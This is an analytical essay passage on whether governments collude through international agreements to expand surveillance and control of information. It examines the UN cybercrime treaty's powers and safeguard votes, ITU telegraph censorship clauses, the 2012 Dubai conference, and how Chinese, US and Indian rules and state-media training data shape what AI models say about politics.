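In *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society*, the political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf (1999) tried to explain why governments so often accept binding commitments. He updated the idea of reason of state, or *raison d'état*, which traditionally means what a state must do to preserve itself, whatever morality or law may require. In Weller's summary, Wolf's version combines governments' interest in keeping their own room for manoeuvre with their interest in securing their rule at home.

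Wolf thought that states used to help one another stay independent of their own societies by threatening one another with war. This resembles Rousseau's account of kings, whose wars gave them a pretext for taxes and armies. Citizens now demand a larger say, and companies and campaign groups operate across borders, so governments need another way to protect their independence. On Wolf's account, they do this by making binding agreements with one another. A government that has promised thirty others to keep a policy can tell its own people that it is unable to change it, even though it helped create that constraint.

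Wolf offered the idea to explain why government becomes less democratic as it becomes more international, which is puzzling if everyone involved is only trying to solve problems. He did not claim that all cooperation works this way. Jürgen Neyer, another German political scientist, studied the committees that work out the details of European rules. According to Weller, he showed that European governments were willing to be bound, and to give up autonomy, in ways that Wolf's explanation does not cover.

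A more serious gap is that premise 3 is meant to cover nearly all governments, while Wolf and Moravcsik describe governments that have strong parliaments, courts or voters to escape from. An autocrat has few such constraints, so he gains much less from this kind of agreement. He may still want other things from it, such as help in reaching exiles, or a treaty he can cite when foreigners criticise his laws. An elected minister who wants fewer limits at home and an autocrat who wants respectability could therefore support the same clause. That would be enough for premise 3, but neither theory shows that it happens.

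### A test on European governments

Moravcsik's theory, unlike ordinary accounts of diplomacy, predicts that governments will sometimes accept international limits on their own powers even if other governments give them nothing in return, provided the limits free them from control at home. Wolf's argument similarly implies that governments under tight control at home should be keener on strong international institutions than governments that already do as they like, because they have more to gain from moving decisions abroad. Researchers can check this by comparing countries.

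Koenig-Archibugi (2004) tested an implication of Wolf's thesis by comparing how much power European governments wanted to give to common institutions in the EU's foreign and security policy. The comparison was useful because some governments wanted institutions that stood above the member states, while others opposed any significant loss of sovereignty. He concluded that what he called "collusive delegation" can be a significant factor in the creation of international institutions.

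The result modestly supports Wolf. The EU then had only fifteen members, and several other explanations fit a group that small. Koenig-Archibugi (2004), in *Explaining Government Preferences for Institutional Change in EU Foreign and Security Policy*, attributed the governments' positions to their countries' power, their sense of a European identity and their constitutional ideas about where sovereignty lies. These factors can be hard to separate from domestic control. In federal Germany, for example, regional governments limit what the national government can do, but politicians are also used to several levels of government sharing power. Either fact could make them comfortable with stronger European institutions.

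Jensen, Slapin and Koenig (2007) instead used a survey of the delegates who negotiated reforms to the same policy to examine whether party ideology or national interest better explained what they wanted. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, proposes that governments use agreements to make their reforms credible, and that their reason to do so depends on how many other politicians and institutions can block them. If so, a tightly constrained government might sign a treaty to convince investors that it will carry out its reforms, without wanting to escape anyone's control.

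The test also concerned what governments wanted, not what happened to citizens afterwards. The result makes it more likely that some democratic governments have the motive Wolf described, but it does not show whether they use the extra freedom against their own people. That could easily differ between foreign policy and policing.

### Three governments and five clauses

The effect of a motive also depends on how governments make decisions together. For example, suppose three governments, A, B and C, hold a conference to decide on five clauses. The invented numbers show what each government would gain or lose from each clause, and what the people of all three countries would gain or lose in total.

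| Clause | A | B | C | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police share data across borders | +2 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Joint investigation of fraud | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Police need a court warrant | +1 | −2 | −2 | +3 |
| Ban on a weapon that only A has | −3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Crime of discrediting the authorities | −1 | +2 | +2 | −3 |

Police in A already need a warrant, so A gives up nothing by accepting a clause requiring one and would like B and C to accept it too. A's government also expects trouble from its own courts and newspapers if it makes criticism a crime, while B and C expect none.

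If governments object to any clause that makes them worse off, only data-sharing and fraud investigation pass under the consensus rule. The public gains 2 from fraud investigation and loses 1 from data-sharing. If two of the three governments are enough to pass a clause, every clause passes except the warrants, and the public's gains and losses cancel out. A body serving only the public would choose fraud investigation, warrants and the weapon ban, worth 7 to the public in total.

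The data-sharing clause passes under consensus because all three governments want it, and the people it harms have no vote. Consensus also blocks the warrants that would have protected them. But it blocks the most harmful of the five clauses too, which would make it a crime to discredit the authorities. B and C both want that clause, and A's objection protects people in all three countries. A two-thirds vote removes that protection, though it also stops A from vetoing the ban on its own weapon. Neither rule is always better for the public. If the new crime did people 1 unit of harm instead of 3, their total under the two-thirds vote would be 2, which is higher than under consensus.

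At real conferences, governments usually trade clauses rather than vote on them one at a time. Whoever writes the draft can make the others choose between the whole package and nothing, as Moravcsik's parliaments must. If A writes the draft, it can offer data-sharing, fraud investigation and warrants together. B and C dislike the warrants but still come out 1 ahead, so they sign, and the public gains 4. If B writes the draft, it can replace the warrants with a clause making it a crime to discredit the authorities. A still comes out 2 ahead and signs, but the public loses 2.

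| How the governments decide | What passes | A | B | C | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on each clause | Data, fraud | +3 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Two-thirds vote on each clause | Data, fraud, weapon ban, new crime | −1 | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Package written by A, all must sign | Data, fraud, warrants | +4 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Package written by B, all must sign | Data, fraud, new crime | +2 | +5 | +5 | −2 |
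| Choice by a body serving the public | Fraud, warrants, weapon ban | −1 | +1 | +1 | +7 |

All three governments gain from B's package, but the public would be better off with no treaty. Economists often recommend unanimity because nobody will agree to something that makes them worse off. Frey describes one such scheme, voting by veto, in which each country makes a proposal and the countries then take turns, in random order, striking out the one they dislike most. He says one of its advantages is that nobody can be exploited. This is true of the countries' representatives, who have the vetoes, but it is true of the people they represent only if each government counts its people's losses as its own.

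Some governments do count their public's losses as their own, at least in part, and the example leaves this out by keeping the public's column separate. If A's voters learned about the data-sharing clause and threatened to vote the government out, A's +2 might turn into a loss, and A would then use its veto to block the clause. A veto helps the governed only when the government that holds it has a reason to use it for them, which is why secrecy matters so much to the theory.

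### How to tell collusion from cooperation

Most cooperation between governments solves real problems. *Global governance* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2019) gives examples such as managing ozone depletion and the spread of financial crises, and banning certain weapons. International institutions help by supplying information, checking whether governments keep their promises and making those promises more credible. The features that look sinister in the minister's case often make such agreements work, because a promise to cut pollution is worth little if the next government can drop it in a week.

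Cooperation may even strengthen citizens' control of their governments. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled how domestic politics affects treaties on global public goods, such as a stable climate. Domestic pressures can make such treaties fail, but negotiators can also design treaties that draw strength from those pressures. He concludes that international cooperation and democratisation reinforce each other. When international organisations perform badly, the cause may be rivalry between governments instead of collusion. According to research by Ranjit Lall that Koenig-Archibugi cites, the main obstacle to good performance is that governments use the organisations for their own narrow interests, which are often parallel interests.

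This objection defeats any general presumption that agreements between governments harm people, which Vaubel did not hold either. It leaves open whether a particular agreement does so. The theories identify motives and opportunities, and almost every government has both, so someone who alleges collusion has to show it case by case. Four findings about a clause would together make a strong case:

1. The clause loosens a control that citizens have over their governments, for instance through courts, elections or a free press.
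2. People lose by it, and the benefits to them, such as fewer crimes, do not make up for the loss.
3. Governments knew of a workable version that would have kept the control, and turned it down.
4. The governments that turned it down include some that are otherwise opponents.

The third finding best distinguishes collusion from honest problem-solving. If sharing data without warrants were the only way to catch fraudsters, governments could choose it for the public's sake. That defence is much weaker once a delegate has proposed warrants and the others have struck them out, although they may still have had a decent reason, such as a shortage of judges. The fourth finding makes it less likely that an alliance was simply pursuing its own advantage. In the invented conference, B and C would meet the third condition but A would not, since A wanted warrants and settled for less.

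What governments do after agreeing a treaty is also evidence of whether they colluded. A government that cited the treaty to obtain a power its parliament had refused it would be doing something very close to what Wolf and Moravcsik describe. It would count against collusion if governments kept a safeguard that disadvantaged all of them, or if their parliaments used the treaty to obtain documents that ministers had kept secret. To show collusion, it is enough to prove that officials knew about the harm and preferred the version of the treaty that caused it, even if they did not mean to harm people.

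Omissions are harder to judge because there is no text to examine. Governments may leave a power unregulated because that suits them all, but also because they distrust one another or have not yet dealt with it. Records of negotiations can help, since they sometimes show who proposed a limit and who opposed it. The United Nations treaty on cybercrime has an unusually full record. Human rights treaties and independent international officials are the most obvious evidence that governments sometimes accept limits they could have refused.

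## Surveillance powers and the UN cybercrime treaty

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal, and many of Russia's opponents have since signed it. Under the treaty, governments must give their police the power to collect electronic evidence and must share that evidence with one another. If governments have a joint interest in surveillance, it should be easiest to find in this treaty.

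Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces the idea for the cybercrime treaty to July 2016, when Russia presented a draft at a security chiefs' forum sponsored by the FSB, its domestic security service. Russia brought a text to the UN in October 2017 and wanted a treaty against "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", among other things. A committee open to all UN members began negotiating in 2022 and approved a very different text in August 2024. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the treaty's secretariat, the General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

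By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the treaty, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States had not. Only three countries had ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty database lists them as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The text is therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to agree on, but no police force has used it yet.

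### What police could do

The table summarises the main powers, using the text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

| Power | What each member must make possible | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving data | Ordering a person or company to keep specified data | Up to 90 days, but renewable |
| Obtaining data | Ordering people to hand over data they hold, and service providers to hand over customers' details | Specified data, or details of a service offered in the country |
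| Searching | Searching computers, then copying or removing what police find | Only on the country's own territory |
| Recording traffic live | Recording who communicates with whom, and when | Only specified communications |
| Recording content live | Recording the messages and calls themselves | Specified communications, for serious offences that national law selects |
| Helping other members | Sharing electronic evidence of any serious crime | Several grounds for refusal; for live recording, members need only "endeavour" to help |

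Members must let their police use most of these powers at home to collect electronic evidence of any crime. They must also require service providers to keep live recording secret, and the treaty sets no date after which a provider may tell the person who was recorded.

The treaty's duty to share evidence with other countries covers every "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. What counts as serious therefore depends on each country's own law. In Thailand, which signed the treaty in Hanoi, insulting the king qualifies because it carries three to fifteen years. Organising a banned Pride march in Hungary would not qualify, since the maximum sentence was one year, but parliament could change that by raising the maximum to four.

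The treaty does not require governments to record everyone. Meduza contrasts it with Russia's "Yarovaya law", under which telecom companies must store all their users' messages for six months. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in *The UN General Assembly and the Fight Against the Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) that nothing in the treaty stops a government from sharing evidence it obtained through such mass storage.

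### How the safeguards are worded

EFF's main criticism is that the treaty makes the surveillance powers mandatory but lets governments decide how to apply the safeguards. The treaty's wording largely supports this. For nearly every power, each member "shall adopt" the necessary laws. The safeguards in Article 24 are those "provided for under its domestic law", which must protect human rights in line with the country's international obligations and keep surveillance proportionate. The article requires review by a judge or another independent body, a right to a remedy and limits on how long surveillance lasts only "as appropriate".

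The treaty requires proportionality and respect for existing human rights obligations, so EFF goes slightly too far in calling these safeguards optional. But those obligations vary by country. China, for instance, has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on free expression, privacy and peaceful assembly.

A country that requires warrants can keep requiring them, and it must apply the same safeguards when it collects evidence for a foreign government. The danger is greater for people who live in countries with weak courts or have fled such countries. Suppose a woman organises a banned march, punishable in her country by five years in prison, and then escapes abroad. The police at home want her emails, which a company in a third country stores.

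Her government can first ask the third country to preserve the emails. That country cannot normally refuse just because organising a march is legal there. The company then has to keep the data, and her government can ask that she not be told. To get the emails, her government must make a second request. The third country may refuse this one if what she did is not a crime there, or if handing over the data would break its privacy laws or damage its "essential interests". It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish her for her political opinions.

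The third country may refuse to help her government, but in most of these situations it does not have to, even if what she did is legal there. Her safety therefore depends on whether its officials sympathise with her or would rather please her government. The treaty gives governments that want to cooperate a procedure and a legal reason to use it, though it does not remove the conflict between governments over exiles.

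Walker and Oliveira, who followed the negotiations for a research group on organised crime, think the treaty's follow-up is weak too. In *The final call* (2024), they note that members need not set up any system for reviewing one another's conduct. The planned UN training would teach police to collect data but not teach judges to supervise them.

### The case for the treaty

UNODC replies that the treaty adapts criminal investigation methods to digital technology and includes human rights safeguards. *Dispatch from Hanoi* (Anjum, 2025) reports that governments at the Hanoi ceremony repeatedly argued that the treaty gives them a shared baseline for defining cybercrime, so that "no state is left behind". Indonesia signed in September 2026. *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026) lists online scams, gambling and child abuse material among the crimes at issue. In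 *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, Agusman and Rosandry (2026) urge their country to ratify the treaty quickly because criminal syndicates ignore borders.

These are serious reasons. A pensioner in Jakarta whose savings have passed through accounts in three countries has little chance of recovering them unless police in all three cooperate. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) cites an Interpol operation in Africa that led to 1,462 arrests and recovered over $105 million. The operation shows how large the problem is, but also that police can already do a good deal without this treaty.

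Defenders can also point to the 2001 Budapest Convention, which European governments drew up with the United States and others. The convention, which has 82 members by Meduza's count, also requires live interception. Its members help one another with electronic evidence of any crime, without a four-year threshold. Democracies therefore wanted these powers long before Russia proposed a treaty. The main change is that any state can join the UN treaty without an invitation.

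EFF thinks the treaty will matter most between countries that have no agreement on legal assistance. Some countries lack one because they are poor and have few diplomats, others because democracies did not trust their courts. The same clause helps police in the first group pursue fraudsters and police in the second pursue dissidents.

### Iran's seven votes

On 8 August 2024, hours before the committee approved the treaty, Iran tried to delete several of its safeguards. If all governments wanted surveillance without limits, those safeguards should have been easy to delete. The UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists how each government voted.

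| What Iran wanted to delete | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reading the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights (Article 6.2) | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Safeguards on police powers (Article 24) | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Right to refuse help with persecution (Article 40.22) | 25 | 109 | 17 |
| "Without right", in the crime of child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Option to limit that crime to material showing real people or visual abuse | 51 | 94 | 10 |
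| "Without right", in the crime of sharing intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
| Option to extend that crime to images of people under 18 who may legally have sex | 34 | 99 | 19 |

Iran needed two-thirds of the votes and fell far short each time. Its support was weakest on Article 24, which limits surveillance most directly, and strongest on a dispute about sexual images. Few governments were willing to demand surveillance powers without any safeguards, at least in public.

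In early 2024 Iran argued for fewer references to human rights, saying that this was not a human rights treaty and that the UN's treaty against corruption contains no such references, according to GI-TOC (2024). Cuba, Egypt, Russia, Saudi Arabia, China and India were among those that agreed. Sudan objected that naming particular rights might imply that they mattered more than others, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. In its *Explanation of Position* (2024), Iran claimed to attach great importance to human rights. But its comparison with the corruption treaty is a poor one, because that treaty, unlike the cybercrime treaty, does not require governments to record people's messages in real time.

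The votes did not split neatly between democracies and dictatorships. India voted to delete both the human rights clause and the right to refuse help with persecution. China abstained on the human rights clause and voted to delete the right to refuse. Rwanda voted to keep all three of the main safeguards, although human rights groups accuse its government of pursuing critics abroad. Rwanda's vote is a reason not to read too much into the large majorities, because a government gives up little by keeping a safeguard when its own law and courts decide what the safeguard means.

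After the votes, the committee approved the treaty without objection. Iran went along with it and signed in Hanoi.

### Crime-fighting and joint interest in one text

Nearly everybody wants the police to stop most of the crimes the treaty defines, such as hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The treaty does not include Russia's speech offences. According to EFF, Russia, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan pressed for a longer list that would have included offences such as desecrating religious values, while the EU, the United States and Costa Rica wanted to keep to computer crimes and a few others. As in the invented conference, disagreement between governments protected their critics.

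The protection is incomplete, because a country that punishes criticism with four years in prison can still ask other members for evidence against the critic. Western governments had fought hard for a short list of crimes, but most accepted evidence powers that cover many other crimes too. Walker and Oliveira found that governments broadly agreed from early on that the powers should apply well beyond the list. Canada and New Zealand, among the few that disagreed, led an attempt to narrow the scope. It failed, and Canada has since signed the treaty anyway.

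Kidnappers and murderers use phones, and a treaty limited to computer crimes would not help the police get their messages. That is a good reason for the treaty to cover violent crimes, but not political ones. Costa Rica proposed letting governments refuse help with political offences, as the Budapest Convention already does, but the final treaty has no such clause. A government can still refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose of a request is persecution, but that is harder to establish than the political nature of the offence.

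The secrecy rules are harder to judge. A suspect who learns that the police are listening will stop talking, so secrecy during an investigation is reasonable. But the treaty could have required providers to reveal the surveillance once the case was closed, which would have served the police nearly as well and let innocent people complain.

On the test for collusion, the record shows that governments left out a workable safeguard and that the broad agreement they reached included opponents. It does not yet show that people have lost control over their governments, or that they have lost more than they gained from better policing. Anjum observed that ministries such as interior and justice, rather than digital ministries, represented most of the signatories in Hanoi, which is a reason to watch for ministers who use the treaty to bypass parliament.

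The American position suggests otherwise. The United States took part in the negotiations, voted against all seven of Iran's motions and did not block the treaty, but has since stayed out of it amid opposition at home. Its absence matters a great deal because many of the largest platforms are based there and much of the world's data is stored there. If governments do have a joint interest in this treaty, domestic politics has so far kept the most important of them from acting on it.

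### Who may watch, and what comes next

In January 2026 governments met in Vienna to write the rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty. They could not agree on how much access to give outsiders such as campaign groups, companies and academics. Tennant, who also follows the talks for GI-TOC, reports that the EU, Japan, Colombia and others wanted broad access. Russia and the African Group, for which Egypt spoke, wanted strict vetting. Opponents of access also wanted clear limits on what observers could discuss, particularly criticism of governments. The chair offered a compromise, the African Group rejected it, and the meeting ended without agreed rules.

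Some governments evidently want to discuss police powers without critics in the room, but others spent a week opposing them. Because of the consensus rule, neither side could impose its position on admitting observers. In the meantime, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, an organisation without UN consultative status can attend the committee's talks only if no member state objects. A single government can therefore keep out a group that has embarrassed it.

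The committee meets again from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). It will mainly discuss a protocol, an additional treaty that could create new crimes. Russia has submitted a draft that covers terrorism, trafficking, extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. Anjum and Abdalla add that it includes a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that do substantial harm, and that accompanying proposals would extend electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI.

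The speech offences that Russia failed to get into the treaty are therefore under discussion again, and they face renewed opposition. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding any crime. The United States considers the negotiations premature, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador would continue with a more limited protocol.

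The voting rule could matter more than the arguments about a protocol. Only members of the main treaty can adopt one, and there must be at least 60 of them. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting are enough. If there were 60 members and all voted, 40 could adopt a protocol and 21 could block it. The EU's 27 countries could block it by themselves, but only if they had ratified the treaty. Governments that stay out because they dislike the treaty would leave the decision to its supporters. A protocol would bind only the countries that join it, so the people most at risk would be those whose own governments wanted it.

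The first ratifications show that a member may have to accept little of the treaty. Qatar has declared that it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, intimate images and the grooming of children, because they conflict with Islamic law and its own laws and values. It made no exception for the surveillance powers. All three countries have also opted out of the clause that would let another member take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

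### Passenger lists and fingerprints

The UN Security Council has imposed some surveillance duties much faster. In December 2017 fighters were returning from Syria and Iraq as the Islamic State group lost its territory there. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, Russia and China, voted for Resolution 2396, which binds every UN member. The resolution requires governments to develop the ability to collect and analyse airline booking records, which can include a traveller's route, contact details and method of payment. They must also keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists and build systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

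The threat was real, since several of the men who killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015 had fought in Syria and travelled back through Europe. But booking records cover every passenger, and the UN has never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. The resolution requires states to respect human rights law, but not to have an independent body check who is on a watch list or how people are removed from it. A government that calls its opponents terrorists can use the required systems against them.

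The resolution fits the theory of collusion better than the cybercrime treaty does, because no national parliament had to approve it. Fifteen governments created a duty for all 193 UN members, and an interior minister in any of them could tell parliament that the matter was settled. Courts could still intervene. In 2022 the European Court of Justice upheld the EU's law on passenger records, which predates the resolution, but only by interpreting it narrowly enough to rule out much of the routine collection on flights within the EU.

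### Governments that buy surveillance on their own

Governments also acquire surveillance technology without any international agreement. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, for example in facial recognition and predictive policing. They included 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. In 2023 he and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments, 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, that since 2011 had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones. Both counts are several years old, and current numbers are probably higher.

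These figures are strong evidence for premise 2, that governments of all kinds want surveillance powers. We can learn little from them about how governments use those powers. Richer countries can afford more cameras, which may be why democracies led the first count, and a camera that reads number plates is less dangerous than software that copies a journalist's phone. The purchases don't show a joint interest either, since governments also use spyware on one another's officials.

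Democracies do not always use these tools well. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the previous government had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, on 578 people over six years. Opposition politicians were among its targets. In the United States, the government fell out with Anthropic partly over the use of the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance. The Polish figures became public because the opposition won an election. The new government inherited the state's surveillance powers, but it had an interest in revealing what its predecessor had wanted to keep secret.

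## Control of information, from telegrams to AI answers

Poles could punish the government that had used Pegasus only if they could read and talk about what it had done. Every government therefore has some reason to care what people say and learn. Governments first agreed on common rules about this when they connected their telegraph lines.

### The right to stop a telegram

In July 1850 Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony, which had all faced revolutions in the previous two years or so, founded a telegraph union. Their agreement, printed in the General Imperial Journal of Laws and Government as *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850*, opened the lines to everyone but let governments send coded messages and put those messages first in the queue. Private senders had to write in German, without code. Telegraph offices could not check the content of a government's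 message, but they had to refuse any private message that "offends against the laws" or that they judged unsuitable on grounds of public good or morality.

A much more varied group met in Paris in 1865, at the meeting that gave rise to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), now a UN agency. The ITU counts twenty signatories to the resulting treaty, the *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris* (1865), including Russia, the Ottoman Empire, Switzerland and the free city of Hamburg. They recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph, but reserved the power to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to "la sécurité de l'État" (the security of the state) or that violated the country's laws, public order or morals.

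The four German-speaking monarchies had told their telegraph offices which messages they must refuse. The twenty states agreed only that each could refuse any message it chose, perhaps because Russia and Switzerland would never have agreed on a list.

Under the 1865 text, a government that stopped a telegram had to tell the sender immediately, and the sender could appeal to the central telegraph administration. The appeal was a weak protection because it could go no further than an office of the same government.

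Nearly every state now belongs to ITU. Under Article 34 of ITU's constitution, which dates from 1992, members may still stop private telegrams that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State or contrary to its laws". They must now follow their national law when they do so, a condition the 1865 clause did not state. But they need to notify only the office that sent the telegram, and not even that office if the notice might endanger the state, and there is no longer a right of appeal. The article's second paragraph lets members cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds without notifying anyone.

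Article 35 allows a member to suspend international service altogether if it informs the other members. Egypt's government used this kind of power in January 2011, when it disconnected almost the whole country from the internet during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Under the constitution, members also promise to keep messages secret, but they may pass them to the authorities to enforce national law.

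A state can block messages on its own territory without any treaty, so the clause adds little to its power. The clause mainly spares the state complaints from other governments when their citizens' messages do not arrive. Governments share this interest, and those with very different ideologies have kept the clause in their treaties for more than 150 years. They have applied it only to private messages, never to one another's.

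The clause does not require any government to censor, however. Switzerland and Russia have both been subject to it, yet their newspapers have been very different. The clause looks only partly like collusion. Governments knew from the 1865 version that they could notify senders and hear appeals, and later texts left out both notice and appeals. But the texts do not show why, and the reason may have been practical, since a clerk could more easily notify someone who had handed in a telegram than someone whose phone call had been cut off.

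### The split in Dubai

In December 2012, delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty last updated in 1988, when hardly anyone used the internet. According to Pepper and Sharp of Cisco, a network equipment company, 89 states signed the new version, led by Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. Another 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and most of Europe.

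Not all of the 55 objected to the text. The Hindu reported that a bloc of just over twenty states followed the United States, while others needed approval from their capitals before they could sign. ITU's secretary-general said that the signatories represented most of the world's people.

The biggest quarrel was over the internet. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and five other governments announced a draft that gave states the right to manage it, including its system of names and addresses. The United States, Britain and others got the internet removed from the treaty. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that a non-binding resolution instead called for all governments to have "an equal role and responsibility" in governing the internet.

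Some African governments also wanted a rule against spam, which was using up a large part of their expensive international bandwidth. Opponents feared that governments would use such a rule to justify filtering what people read. The conference adopted a vague article on bulk messages and added that the treaty does "not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications".

On the second-to-last night of the Dubai conference, delegates added a sentence to the treaty affirming their human rights obligations. Some governments then asked to add a right of states to access telecommunication services, which Sudan and Cuba had first proposed because of the sanctions against them. One delegate objected that "human rights are for individuals, not for States", according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Iran called for what became the conference's only formal vote, and the majority approved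 the addition. The United States, Britain and Sweden then announced that they would not sign the treaty.

Pepper and Sharp think this late change did more than any other dispute to split the conference. The countries that refused to sign gave broader reasons. CDT's *WCIT Watch Day 11*, a report by a digital rights group, cites as reasons both the provisions on security and spam and the resolution on the internet. The American delegation said the treaty should not extend to internet governance or content.

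In Dubai, some of the most powerful governments in the world turned down a chance to gain more control of information by acting together, which is good evidence that governments don't always take such chances. They had reasons besides free speech, since many of the largest internet companies were American and did well without intergovernmental rules. Cisco also had a commercial stake, which may have influenced Pepper and Sharp's account.

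But both camps remained in the ITU, and the conference could not change Article 34 because it was revising the Regulations, not the constitution. Although the governments disagreed about how far they should run the internet together, each still had the right to cut off messages at home.

### What governments require of AI models

When a censor stops a telegram, the sender still knows what she wanted to say, but someone who asks an AI model whether she may hold a march may never learn that she has the right to if the answer leaves it out. Srivastava and Bullock warn that governments could use AI to shape which rights people think they have, for example by playing down privacy to make facial recognition more acceptable.

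China has the most detailed rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image, as well as content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

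The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how developers should do this. They may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". A foreign newspaper would fail this test if one article in ten supported separatism. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The suggested test has at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more on each type of political or discriminatory content but only 20 on each of the other risks, such as defamation or invasion of privacy.

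The standard also discourages models from avoiding politics. Developers should keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The standard's American translators note that it is unclear how strictly officials enforce these provisions.

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", so it defines neutrality partly by the president's side in a political dispute. But the order covers only government purchases, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

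The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the two principles into their purchasing rules. It expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers in May to apply the guidance. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance mainly makes sellers disclose how they built and modified their models, and it does not ban any particular model.

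In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister in his government declared that the answer broke Indian law. The technology ministry responded on 1 March by telling large platforms to get its permission before offering untested AI models to Indians, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested.

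| Country | Who has to comply | What the government wants | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, including from abroad | Core socialist values; no subversion, separatism or harm to the nation's image | Warnings, suspension or prosecution; blocking of foreign services |
| United States | Companies selling language models to federal agencies, with exceptions for national security systems | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Loss of the contract, and the cost of removing the model |
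| India (March 2024) | Large platforms offering AI models to Indian users | No threat to elections; at first, permission for untested models | Threat of prosecution, though the ministry called the document an advisory |

Ordinary Americans can use a model that fails the president's test, while people in mainland China cannot lawfully get one that fails their government's test. The difference is smaller in practice than it appears in the table, because companies may not want to build separate models. A company that changes its model to win a federal contract might sell the changed version to everyone, and people around the world download models that Chinese developers publish.

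All three governments wanted to influence how AI talks about politics, which supports premise 2. But they could hardly agree on a doctrine. A model trained to promote core socialist values would violate the American principle of neutrality unless its developer disclosed that training, and one trained to be neutral about socialism would violate the Chinese rule.

### What models learn from state media

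Governments can also influence AI without giving developers orders, because a model's training text includes a lot of state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. In several languages with little text online, state media make up a large share of the web data available for training, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur, whose speakers mostly live under Chinese rule in Xinjiang.

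In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes models' answers. They asked models about politics in many countries, using both English and each country's main language, and compared the answers. Answers were more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a version of this test on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, in 38 countries and reports the same pattern. At least 70% of each language's speakers lived in the country concerned, so the model was more likely to have learned the language from text produced there.

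This comparison alone cannot show that state media caused the difference. For example, governments that control the press also scare citizens into silence, which would reduce criticism online even if state media published nothing. Waight and colleagues therefore examined China more closely. They found state-coordinated articles in public collections of web text, showed that commercial models had memorised some of this material, and linked it to answers that favoured the government. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, the affected models included ones built by Anthropic and OpenAI, which Chinese censors do not control.

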